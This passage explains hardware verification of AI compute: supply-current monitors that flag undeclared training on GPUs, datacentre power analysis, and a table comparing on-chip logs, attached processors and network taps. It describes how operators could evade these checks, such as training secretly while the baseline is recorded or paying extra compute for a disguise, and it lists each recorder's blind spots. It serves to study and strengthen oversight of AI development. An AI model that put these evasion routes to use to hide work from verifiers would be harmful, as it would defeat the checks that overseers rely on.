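Power measurements don't depend on the chip's firmware or the network. Their weakness has been that a prover might shape its power use to resemble permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a coil around an accelerator's supply cable, which measures the current without cutting into the wire. A statistical model learned the pattern of permitted work (inference and idling) from recordings the operator had declared. It needed no examples of cheating because it flagged anything that didn't fit that pattern.

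In 23.4 hours of recordings, the model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated between training and declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, usually within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to look for patterns across many chips or wait for repeated alarms. The quality of the declared recordings matters even more. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor treated almost all idle time as suspicious, which an operator would notice at once. If the operator secretly trained during the recording, however, the monitor could learn to accept training and raise no alarm.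 The verifier would therefore need to supervise the recording, perhaps by re-running the declared work on a machine it controls.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre, using synthetic data. The test caught most hidden runs within a day. The best disguise went undetected for a day in about one case in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. Neither method identifies which model the chips were training, so inspectors could use an alarm to decide where to look, but not as a substitute for a hash.

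### The recorders compared

None of these recorders covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

| | On-chip logs | Attached processors | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they record | Hashes of weight shards at random moments | Hashes of the accelerator's memory, and possibly a count of its operations | Hashes of all traffic that crosses a boundary |
| Whom the parties must trust | The chipmaker and whoever signs its firmware | The maker of the host or security processor, and the enclosure | Each side trusts its own devices; both inspect the glass splitters and guard the building |
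| Fit with existing hardware | Only where a firmware update can add logging | Some hosts might serve; FlexHEG needs a new processor and enclosure for each accelerator | Good in principle, but nobody has built the full gateway |
| What they miss | Work between snapshots, and weights outside the recorded memory | Activity between records, and memory contents that the prover falsifies on the way to the processor | Weights and computation that stay inside, and results small enough to leak |
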